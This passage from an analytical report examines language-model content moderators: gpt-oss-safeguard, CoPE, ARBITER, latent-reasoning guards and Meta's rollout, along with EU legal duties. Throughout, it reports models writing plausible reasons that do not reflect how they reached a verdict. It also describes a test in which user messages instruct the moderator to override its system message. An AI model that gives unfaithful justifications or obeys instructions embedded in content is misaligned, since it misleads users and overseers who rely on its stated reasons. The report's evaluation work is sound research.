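The approach grew out of a way of testing policies. In August 2023, OpenAI described how its policy experts labelled a small set of examples and had GPT-4 label the same ones from the written policy alone. Where the labels differed, the experts used GPT-4's reasons to help find ambiguous wording, which they rewrote before trying again. GPT-4 was a prompted general model, whereas the newer systems are trained specifically to apply written policies.

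### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that anyone can download, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Both exceed the 15-billion-parameter limit for a small model, although TechInformed reports that the smaller one runs on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Each model receives a policy and a piece of content, and writes its reasoning before its verdict. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documentation places the policy in the system message, which holds the operator's instructions, and the answer ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

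The models follow the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched an expert's. OpenAI writes that this taught the tool to reason about how a policy leads to a judgement, but a reward based on the verdict does not measure whether the reasons are sound.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results, in per cent:

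| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The first column looks low because an answer counts as right only if the model classifies the text correctly under every policy in the prompt. For example, a model that classified 90 per cent of texts correctly under each of seven policies would score about 48 per cent if its errors were independent. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used.

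The most informative comparison is between each safeguard model and the gpt-oss model from which OpenAI made it. The extra training added 11.5 and 13.8 points on the internal test, but only 2.5 to 4.2 points on the two public datasets. The models may have gained more on the internal test because they became better at reading policies in general, or because they became familiar with OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI does not say whether the tested policies appeared in training. Only the general improvement would help a platform with very different rules.

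OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. This concession is more credible than the favourable results because it goes against the company's interest, and it is consistent with the Reddit comparison. The models are also too slow to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner, but even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of total computing power in some recent launches.

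OpenAI warns that the models' reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. It chose not to train the reasoning directly, saying that doing so could make such reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI doesn't report how often the reasoning misstates a policy. Its two hallucination tests use factual questions, many of them about people, so they don't measure this error.

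OpenAI also tested whether a user's message could make the models say "access granted" against their system message. This matters for moderation because people can include instructions to the moderator in their posts. The 20-billion-parameter safeguard model resisted 51 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the original gpt-oss model. The larger safeguard model resisted 73 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for its original version. OpenAI considers this less important for models that users do not talk to directly, but a moderation model still processes text that users write. A test using posts that include instructions about the verdict would show how serious the weakness is.

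### Policy models that give no reasons

Other developers leave out the reasoning. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Zentropi and a method called Contradictory Example Training, which is meant to teach the model to interpret policies instead of memorising them. The training data includes the same content under policies that require different labels, so remembering the content's label would not help. The slug post, for instance, could appear once under a ban on threats to people, labelled "acceptable", and once under a ban on all talk of killing, labelled "violation".

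Zentropi's method targets the failure that Mishra and colleagues found by shuffling a codebook's definitions. Their test would be a good check on whether the method works.

The first public version, CoPE-A-9B, appeared in July 2025, according to *Zentropi CoPE* by ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety software. PromptLayer's *cope-a-9b* lists it as Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fine-tuned with LoRA. Zentropi's *Content Classifiers That Follow Your Policy* describes the CoPE models as "single-pass", meaning they return a label without writing reasons first.

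Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* introduces a successor based on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model that uses about 4 billion parameters for each token. The new model accepts up to 256,000 tokens, enough for even Meta's full policy.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* states that the 9-billion-parameter version matches GPT-4o at labelling content by any set of criteria. GPT-4o is now a weak baseline, and it did worse than the fine-tuned models on Reddit. ROOST recommends CoPE-B for a different stage of moderation from slower reasoning models, but ROOST works with both OpenAI and Zentropi, so this is a partner's assessment. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's engineers track their work, they are installing CoPE-B as an experimental service, which could eventually provide an independent test.

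PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, is even smaller. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* describes a 1-billion-parameter version that reads a policy and a text and returns a probability for each category. The model can use either a fixed list of harms or categories that the platform names and defines in short rules. It is cheap to run because it generates no text. However, short rules may leave out the exceptions that improved verdicts on Bluesky posts.

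FriendliAI offers a similar model from Mistral with 3 billion parameters. It gives a single yes-or-no output, whose score a platform can compare with a threshold. Chegini and colleagues' tests support this design, since scores taken without written reasoning worked better under strict limits on false alarms. But the output does not show which part of the policy a post broke, so a moderator has to work that out.

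Hugging Face's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a 4-billion-parameter model from the chip maker NVIDIA that accepts custom policies and can either give a quick label or write out its reasoning first.

### Meta's experiments with rewards

Meta's reinforcement-learning study gives more detail on how training can damage the reasons models give. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on three yes-or-no moderation tasks, identified only as Task1, Task2 and Task3. The data come from Meta's products, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiments.

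In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to copy a given answer. In Meta's method, it writes several answers to the same prompt, and each receives a reward *R*. The training then compares each answer with the average for its group:

advantage = (*R* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four answers are right and only right answers get a reward of 1, the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones have −1. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

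When the reward depended on the final label, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. By the end, the model wrote almost nothing before "True" or "False". Training did not reinforce the reasons because they did not help the model earn the reward.

The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro and a hallucination detector to check the reasoning. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it increasingly invented or misread instructions. When they fine-tuned the model on examples first, its reasoning stayed orderly, but it made more claims that the policy or the evidence did not support. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model was writing plausible reasons to fit the expected label.

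The developers measured the unsupported claims but did not test this explanation for them by changing the reasoning or the post, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker. Their results also show that counting hallucinations per answer can mislead. As the reasoning got shorter, the measured rate of factual errors fell only because the model made fewer claims that could be wrong.

To repair the reasoning, they combined four rewards with equal weight:

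*R* = ¼ (label + format + length + rubric)

The format reward requires the reasoning and answer to follow a set structure, and the length reward favours reasoning within a target range. For the rubric reward, another language model or human annotations check specific parts of the argument, such as whether it correctly compares two profile pictures. The F1 scores on Task1 were:

| Rewards | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
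|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| All four | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Requiring longer reasoning did not help Qwen3, but checking the content of that reasoning added 12 points. This improvement is uncertain because the ranges given for the scores (95 per cent or similar) overlap, at 0.41 to 0.58 with the label and format rewards and 0.51 to 0.71 with all four rewards. Even with all four, only 54 per cent of each model's flags were right. The steady rise in the rubric score during training is weak evidence that the reasons became truer, since the model was being trained to raise that score.

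### How many labels Meta needed

At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples. Expert reviewers then train for a couple of months, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

Models trained with reinforcement learning on 661 labelled examples for Task1 and 200 for Task3 often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. With thousands of fine-tuning examples, combining the two methods gave the best results, and adding reinforcement learning typically raised recall by 5 to 15 points at a threshold where 90 per cent of flags were right.

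In another experiment, the researchers had Qwen3 answer each of 677 labelled examples six times and kept the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. This fits the formula, because a post on which the model always gives the same answer gives it little to learn from. A platform could use the same method to decide which posts to label, since finding disagreements does not require labels. But the researchers tested this on only one task. The scores are also not comparable with the 0.61 in the table above, which is also for Qwen3 on Task1, because the two experiments must have differed in their test data or settings.

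The savings on labels also depend on the training settings. On Task1, recall at 90 per cent precision rose from 0.18 to 0.81 when the researchers increased the number of examples per training step from 128 to 1,024. Reinforcement learning also needs more computing per example, because the model writes many answers to each prompt.

Training may not teach the model much that is new. On Task2, it raised the share of correct single answers from 72 to 82 per cent. When Liu and colleagues instead sampled 32 answers from each model and required at least half to be right, the scores were 77 per cent before training and 83 per cent after. They interpret this as the model more reliably choosing answers that it could already produce.

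The developers also found that models were overconfident after writing out their reasoning, as Chegini and colleagues did. Their best remedy was to have the model give a first verdict, answer several narrower questions about the post, and then give a final verdict. On Task3, this raised recall at 90 per cent precision from 5 to 59 per cent. On Task2, averaging the scores from four separate rounds of reasoning raised the same measure by only about five percentage points.

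### Arguing for both verdicts

GuardReasoner and similar models learn from reasons that another model wrote after seeing the correct label. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, argue that this teaches a model to justify one verdict without considering the other. Their guard model, ARBITER, addresses this one-sided reasoning. It judges chatbot prompts against short, fixed definitions of "safe" and "unsafe", so its tests do not show how well it would apply a platform's policy.

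ARBITER first writes the best case that the prompt is safe and the best case that it is unsafe, in at most 24 tokens each. It then compares them in at most 40 tokens, names the winner, and gives a label. If the label is "unsafe", it also quotes the words that make the prompt unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the arguments for the training data without seeing the labels, and the researchers then fine-tuned the same model on them.

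A label is only one or two tokens among more than a hundred, so ordinary training gives it little weight. Islam and colleagues instead average the error within each part of the answer before adding the parts together:

total error = 1.0 × label + 1.0 × quoted words + 0.5 × winner + 0.1 × reasoning + 0.1 × formatting + 0.2 × alignment

The last term encourages the comparison to agree with the argument for the correct label. The table shows F1 scores for versions trained on the Aegis 2.0 dataset:

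| Training | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and quotes only, ordinary error | 83.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| Both arguments, ordinary error | 77.8 | 81.6 | 68.6 |
| One line of reasoning, weighted error | 86.8 | 83.3 | 70.4 |
| Both arguments, weighted error (ARBITER) | 87.1 | 84.4 | 71.9 |

Weighting the error matters more than adding the second argument. Without the weighting, arguing for both sides did worse than giving no reasons in eight of nine comparisons across the three training sets. When the error was weighted, two arguments beat a single line of reasoning in all six tests on datasets other than the one used for training, by an average of 1.7 points, but had no such advantage on the training datasets. The researchers did not train the label-only version with the weighted error, so the weighting could account for much of ARBITER's lead over that version.

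Two annotators checked ARBITER's reasoning on 200 prompts and found that in about 15 per cent, the final label did not agree with the comparison that was supposed to decide it. GPT-4 made the same kind of error with the question about coworkers' racist remarks. ARBITER's training method may have caused some of its contradictions. The comparisons in the training data came from a model that had not seen the labels, but the winner given after each one always matched the correct label. ARBITER therefore learned from some examples in which the winner contradicted the comparison. The 40-token limit may also have cut off some comparisons before they reached a conclusion.

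The written comparison agreed with the human label in about 80 per cent of the 200 cases. ARBITER's error rates on the full test set imply that its final label would be right about 86 per cent of the time on an even mix of safe and unsafe prompts. The final label seems to depend on information that the written comparison leaves out.

ARBITER's quotations did better in a test of faithfulness. When the researchers took prompts that ARBITER had correctly called unsafe and deleted all the words it had quoted, the average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. But removing "build a bomb" from a request also makes the request less dangerous, so any good classifier would become less confident that it was unsafe. Deleting an equal number of other words would have been a useful comparison. The test also covers only ARBITER's quotations,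 not its arguments.

One version of ARBITER wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with violent words, so it seems to cope with phrases like "kill a computer process". But it wrongly flagged 38 per cent of the safe prompts in Aegis 2.0, so a low false-positive rate on one dataset does not guarantee a low rate on another. Arguing for both sides also took about ten times as long as giving a label directly, at 0.664 seconds per prompt compared with 0.067.

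### Reasoning without words

A model can also do extra computation before its verdict without writing anything. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained a guard model, CoLaGuard, to do this. A language model normally turns its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a word and reads that word as its next input. CoLaGuard instead feeds back a mixture of the internal state and the words it was most likely to produce. It repeats this six times before giving its labels.

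The researchers first trained the model to write the GuardReasoner explanations, then replaced the written steps with hidden ones in stages. The 8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 83.8 on prompts and replies, the same as GuardReasoner, and took 342 milliseconds per item instead of 4,408.

Sai and colleagues also tested the finished model with fewer hidden reasoning steps. Its F1 was 80.9 with no hidden steps, 82.3 with two, 82.4 with four and 83.8 with six. This shows that the trained model uses the steps, but it doesn't show that a guard model needs them, because this one was trained to answer after six steps and not after fewer.

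CoLaGuard mostly removes the text where a reader could find false reasoning, rather than preventing the false reasoning itself. The researchers acknowledge that hidden reasoning may make biases from the training data harder to detect.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, try to restore readable explanations. Their guard model also reasons in hidden states, but it determines when to stop, after at most six steps. If a moderator asks for an explanation, a separate 1-billion-parameter model writes one from the conversation and the hidden states. The 8-billion-parameter version of the guard takes 57 milliseconds to give a verdict and another 245 for an explanation, while GuardReasoner takes 792 to produce its reasons and verdict together.

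They also provide stronger evidence that hidden reasoning can improve verdicts. Starting from the same GuardReasoner models, they trained one version with hidden reasoning and another to give labels directly. The version with hidden reasoning scored 1.2 to 2.1 F1 points higher at all three model sizes. Each comparison used a single training run, but repeated runs of the full method varied by only about 0.2 points.

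Liu, Li and colleagues also retested CoLaGuard, a rare case of one developer checking another's results, though the two are competitors. Their scores on the standard tests were almost the same as those CoLaGuard's creators had found. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that includes attempts to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, CoLaGuard scored 88.5 while GuardReasoner scored 96.6, a weakness that did not show up on the standard tests. ReALGuard's 8-billion-parameter version scored 95.7, slightly below GuardReasoner.

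The evidence that its explanations reflect the hidden reasoning is much weaker. Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged 87.7 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter version's explanations acceptable, and people who checked 386 explanations agreed with its judgements on 95 per cent of them. But a brief or incomplete explanation could pass if it broadly fitted the conversation. An explanation writer that saw only the conversation, not the hidden states, still reached 83.8 per cent, so most of the explanations' quality comes from reading the text. Mayne and colleagues similarly found that one model could explain another's answers almost as well as its own.

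The training data give another reason for doubt. The explanation writer learned from shortened versions of the reasons in GuardReasoner's training data. GPT-4o had written those reasons to match known labels, so the explanation writer learned to produce arguments that fit a given verdict, regardless of how the guard model reached it.

In one failure, a user asked whether "digoxen" was fatal, and the chatbot answered that it was not. Digoxin is a heart drug that can kill in an overdose. ReALGuard wrongly labelled the reply harmless, and its explanation repeated the chatbot's false claim and called the reply "factual information without any negative implications". Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations need not reflect the real cause of a decision. One way to test whether an explanation does so would be to change the hidden states and see whether the verdict and the explanation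 change together.

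## Language models as moderators on real platforms

Meta is replacing much of the human review on Facebook and Instagram with language models. The company reports that the models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, but some of its employees describe wrongful removals that users struggle to reverse. Outsiders can't tell from either account how accurate the models are.

### Meta's switch to language models

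Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside companies, such as Accenture, that employ people to review posts. It did not name the technology, but Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta had begun testing tools built on large language models.

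Meta already used a great deal of automation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, recalls that in 2018 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told US senators that AI had flagged 99 per cent of the ISIS and Al Qaida content the company removed, before any person saw it. That figure covers only removed posts, so it doesn't show how many terrorist posts stayed up or how many harmless ones the software took down. In 2026, language models also judge posts that Meta would previously have sent to a person.

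Meta reported that in early tests the new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught and cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80 per cent. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60 per cent lower. Meta also said the systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages.

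These examples all involve scams, impersonation, stolen accounts or solicitation. In several of them, the system could use evidence besides the wording of a post, such as a login from a new location or a suspicious web address. Meta gave no results for hate speech, threats or satire, where the verdict often depends on what the author meant.

In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company planned to raise the share to 90 per cent or more for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year, but Meta denied that cost was the reason for the change. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* both summarise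 the story.

The plan reported in June covers only some types of content, but people sometimes quote its 90 per cent figure as if it covered all of them. For example, *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from APC, an international network of digital-rights groups, describes a plan to replace 90 per cent of Meta's content moderation.

Meta's approach combines the two methods compared in earlier sections. It had been using Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model, and in June it was moving staff to its own model, Muse Spark. The training material included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online. If Meta cuts human review, it will have fewer new decisions to train on, especially about recent slang and events.

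*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often more AI. In March, Meta had promised that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. Both statements could be true if people review only the appeals that an automated system passes on to them.

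*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews with Meta employees that the Guardian published on 25 November. The employees said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said that even users who knew someone at Meta had trouble reaching anyone who could help with a complicated case.

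Employees can see problems that outsiders cannot, but those quoted gave no error counts, and their company is cutting moderation jobs. The cuts also make it hard to isolate the models' effect. If a smaller team takes longer to reverse wrongful removals, users can be worse off even when the model makes no more mistakes than the reviewers did.

Moderation can get worse after staff cuts, as it did on X, formerly Twitter. APC describes a rise in hate and misinformation after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and dismantled much of its safety operation. One monitoring group found that use of derogatory terms for transgender people rose by 62 per cent. APC also blames the return of suspended accounts and the sale of verification badges, so the increase can't be attributed to staff cuts alone.

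### Checking Meta's figures

Meta rejected claims of political bias in its reply to the Guardian. It said that in its latest tests the new systems, on average, made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10 per cent more actual violations. It added that users can appeal.

Both figures are relative to the human reviewers' results, so what they mean depends on how accurate the reviewers were. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models would wrongly remove 87 posts and correctly remove 990, compared with the reviewers' 900. The share of removals that are wrong would fall from 10 to about 8 per cent. If the reviewers had wrongly removed 400 of the 1,000, about 35 per cent of the models' removals would still be wrong.

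It is also unclear whether Meta counted mistakes per post reviewed or in total. If it counted them per post, wrongful removals could still increase, because software can review far more posts than people can. If mistakes per post fell by 13 per cent, reviewing 15 per cent more posts would cancel the improvement, and reviewing twice as many would increase total mistakes by 74 per cent.

An average can also hide the weakness in other languages that employees described. Suppose 80 per cent of the test posts were in languages where the models made 25 per cent fewer mistakes than people, and the other 20 per cent were in languages where they made 35 per cent more. If the human error rate was the same in both groups, the models would make 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall. Meta's reply does not give the mix of languages, the types of content or the number of posts tested.

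Results probably vary by type of content. In March, Meta reported more than 60 per cent fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation. If that category is part of the 13 per cent average and Meta measured both the same way, the models must have done worse than average on other content.

The figures may not describe the model Meta uses now. heise online and The Decoder reported the same 13 and 10 per cent in June, when Meta was telling staff to switch from Gemini to Muse Spark. Five months later, Meta gave them as the result of its "latest tests". The new model may have matched the old one, or Meta may have repeated an earlier result. Which model Meta tested could matter, because even a routine update to GPT-4o changed its results on Reddit comments.

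Outsiders also need to know who decided which verdicts were mistakes. Ordinary reviewers would be a poor standard for a test that compares the models with them. Another language model might share the tested model's errors, and people who have already seen the model's verdict tend to shift their own judgment towards it. The best judges would be experts who label each post independently. Meta has such experts, since its reinforcement-learning study used reviewers with months of training.

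According to heise online, critics inside Meta also consider the company's performance measures insufficient, but Meta disputes this. Even a well-designed test of the models' verdicts would not show whether their reasons were true.

### Reasons that the law requires

Article 17 of the *Digital Services Act*, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a company to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts their content as illegal or contrary to its terms. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers reduced visibility as well as removal. The duty therefore normally applies to shadow-banning, where a platform hides a post from others without telling its author. An insider told the Financial Times that Meta's models had shadow-banned harmless content.

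The platform must state the facts it relied on, the law or rule the content broke, and why the content broke it. *Article 17*, an unofficial guide to the provision, notes that the platform must also disclose its use of automation. A hallucinated step could therefore make a required statement false.

Suppose the gardening forum removes the post about wiping out slugs and tells the author that the post threatened a neighbour. The author can see the mistake and quote the post in an appeal. If the forum instead claims that its rules ban all talk of killing, the author has to read the rules to discover the error. Some users would stop posting about pest control.

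An unfaithful justification causes a different problem. Suppose a model removed a post about greenfly because of the phrase "wipe out every last one", but its stated reason was that the post threatened a neighbour. The author could disprove that reason and win the appeal without anyone discovering the real cause, and the model might then remove the next post about greenfly because of a similar phrase.

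Fine-tuned classifiers that return only a score make this more likely. The platform can attach the text of the rule, which may be too general to explain the decision, or have a language model write a more specific explanation afterwards. The law requires the facts relied on "in taking the decision", but the language model may cite facts that had nothing to do with it. Veldanda's experiment, in which models justified almost any decision they were given, suggests that such explanations would usually sound reasonable. A platform could reduce the risk by having the model that makes the decision identify the relevant words and rule first, then checking the words against the post and the rule against the policy.

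Article 15 requires most platforms to report on their automated moderation at least once a year. The reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", as quoted by Prighter. Under Article 42, the largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, must break these indicators down by official EU language. The breakdown should reveal a large gap in accuracy between English and Bulgarian, but not one between English and Arabic or Hindi, which are not official EU languages. The duty concerns the accuracy of the tools, so a platform could report a low error rate for a system that gave correct verdicts with false reasons.

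Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users challenge moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain. Platforms may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The article does not require a person to make the original decision or specify how closely staff must examine a complaint. A reviewer who approves a model's recommendation after a few seconds might therefore satisfy the wording while adding little protection.

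Article 12 also requires companies to give users a means of communication that does not rely solely on automated tools, according to a summary in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. If the only way to appeal in the EU were through more AI, as Constantin describes, the platform could breach both articles, though neither protects users outside the EU.

EU lawmakers may change these rules. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Jacques Delors Centre, describes proposed amendments to EU laws on data, privacy, cybersecurity and AI, followed by a wider review of digital law planned for early 2027. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) named the Digital Services Act among the laws the EU could reform as a result of that review.

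### The case for automation and its critics' conditions

No realistic number of people could review everything on a platform the size of Facebook. In Checkstep's *Who Watches the Automated Watchmen*, a former member of Meta's Adult Nudity team recalls that the team received over a million pieces of reported content a day between 2020 and 2022. At the 18 seconds per post that Snapchat's moderators typically took, reviewing a million posts a day for this one type of violation would require 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight hours without a break. Checkstep sells moderation software, so it benefits from this argument, but the estimate doesn't depend on how well its products work.

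Speed matters most when a post can do harm before it is reviewed. People can lose money to a scam advertisement while it waits for review, and graphic footage can reach many people before a moderator sees it. A small model can check a post before it appears, though it can also block a harmless one.

Automation can also spare people from looking at disturbing material. EFF treats this as the main benefit of automation, because human moderators are often poorly paid and the work often does serious harm to their mental health. But people must still label the examples used for training, so some of the exposure moves from moderators to labelers. Meta's plan to have models do the repetitive review of graphic content would help most if people did not have to keep labeling new examples of that content.

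Neither EFF nor the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, opposes automation altogether. In 2020, EFF argued that the automation platforms added during the pandemic should be temporary. It now accepts that automated moderation is permanent and asks under what conditions companies should use it. The former Meta employee writing for Checkstep thinks it was unrealistic to demand that the added automation be temporary, but agrees with EFF about transparency and appeals.

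EFF's eight recommendations, published on 10 July, would give people a larger role than Meta's plan does. Automated systems could flag posts and prioritize them for review, but should not replace moderators. Users should be able to explain the context of a removed post, and human moderators should decide appeals promptly. EFF also calls for regular bias checks, especially for conflict zones and languages with little training data. It opposes laws that force platforms to automate moderation, because a platform under pressure to remove content quickly may choose software that removes too much.

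EFF cites leaked Meta documents showing that software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. The figure describes older software, not Gemini or Muse Spark, but it shows why a platform should publish results for each language. Moderation automated in 100 languages could still work badly in many of them.

The Oversight Board is more optimistic about what language models could do. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to the March announcement and listed fewer wrongful removals and better explanations among the possible benefits. They also warned about bias, hallucinations and misunderstood humour, and urged Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. They worried that models might effectively decide what people may say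 without human rights at the centre of those decisions.

The Oversight Board opened research on 1 October 2026 that will produce guidance for the whole industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks for public comments on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, how to prevent hallucinated output, and when to pass a case to a person. It will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. This could make its advice better informed, but readers won't be able to check conclusions that rest on data Meta keeps private.

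CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, responded that moderation must account for context and treat accounts with large audiences consistently. Reading posts more accurately would help with context, but consistency may depend on the company's choices, since a platform that protects popular accounts can keep doing so after it replaces its reviewers.

### Combining small models, large models and people

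A platform can use a small model on every post, a larger model on some posts, and people for the hardest cases and appeals. OpenAI works partly this way, using small classifiers to select content for its slower Safety Reasoner. This reduces computation, but any violation the small model confidently clears never reaches the later stages.

The Reddit results allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. On the imagined platform with a million comments and 5 per cent violations, the fine-tuned Mistral NeMo flags about 248,000 comments. If GPT-4o then checks only those, the platform acts only on comments that both models flag, and the models' errors are independent, it acts on about 17,400 violations and 29,300 acceptable comments. About 37 per cent of these flags are correct, compared with 16 per cent for Mistral NeMo alone and 14 per cent for GPT-4o alone.

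GPT-4o would have to read only a quarter of the comments. But the combined system would catch 35 per cent of the violations, compared with 78 per cent for Mistral NeMo alone, and most of its flags would still be wrong. The two models would probably agree more often than independent ones, which would raise the number of both violations caught and false alarms. Zhan and colleagues did not test this combination.

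Human reviewers could look at the comments flagged by both models instead of letting the software remove them. At 18 seconds per comment, this would take about 233 hours, compared with 1,239 hours for everything that Mistral NeMo flagged. The platform would save four fifths of the reviewers' time but find fewer than half as many violations. For threats of violence, it might reasonably choose to review everything that Mistral NeMo flagged.

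Sending only unclear cases to the larger model could miss fewer violations. The platform would set two thresholds for the small model's scores. It would leave up posts that score below the lower threshold, act on those above the higher one and send the rest to the larger model. This works only if the posts the small model misjudges score between the thresholds. Chegini and colleagues' results therefore favour a first model that writes no reasons. The platform would still need to test its thresholds on ordinary posts, where violations are rare.

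A platform could also find unclear cases by training the same small classifier twice and passing on the posts that the two versions label differently. At the disagreement rate in the larger experiment by Gomez and colleagues, it would pass on about 83,000 posts in a million, though the two versions would probably disagree less often on everyday posts. Neither this method nor using two thresholds finds mistakes that a model makes confidently every time.

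A platform could also use prompted and fine-tuned models to check each other, since they made different mistakes on Reddit. It could send cases where the models disagree to human reviewers, but one reviewer per case may not be enough, because the researchers who compared Gemma's and Qwen's verdicts on Bluesky posts often disagreed with each other.

A large model can label examples to train a small one instead of judging every live post itself. Ma and colleagues' experiment supports this use, provided that people also label the examples so that the platform can filter out the large model's errors. If a platform trained its small models only on a large model's labels, they could repeat its errors much faster.

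Small models can also make the decision while a larger one explains it, as in MoMoE for Reddit. Its developers' checks do not show whether this improves moderators' decisions. Still, an explanation based on the models' scores is safer than one based only on the post and the final label.

Appeals are most useful when the user can supply context the model lacked. If "the Slugs" is a rival allotment team, the user can explain the joke and a reviewer can check whether the team exists. *Watch Your Language* supplies some evidence for this, since giving GPT-3.5 the preceding comment corrected false positives far more often than missed violations.

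The reviewer of an appeal should see the post, the rule and the user's explanation before the model's argument, because people are more likely to accept a wrong verdict after reading a one-sided case for it. A second model could gather the relevant conversation and earlier decisions, but if it also recommends an outcome, the appeal may end in the same mistake.

Appeals also miss many errors, since some users never complain and few people will complain about a violation they haven't seen. In the two-stage Reddit example, about 32,600 violations would stay up among some 953,000 unflagged comments, so a person who checked 1,000 of those comments at random would find about 34. Regular checks like this would let a platform estimate how many violations its models miss. Checking a separate sample of removals, including those nobody appealed, would show how often the models wrongly remove posts and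 whether the reasons sent to users are true.
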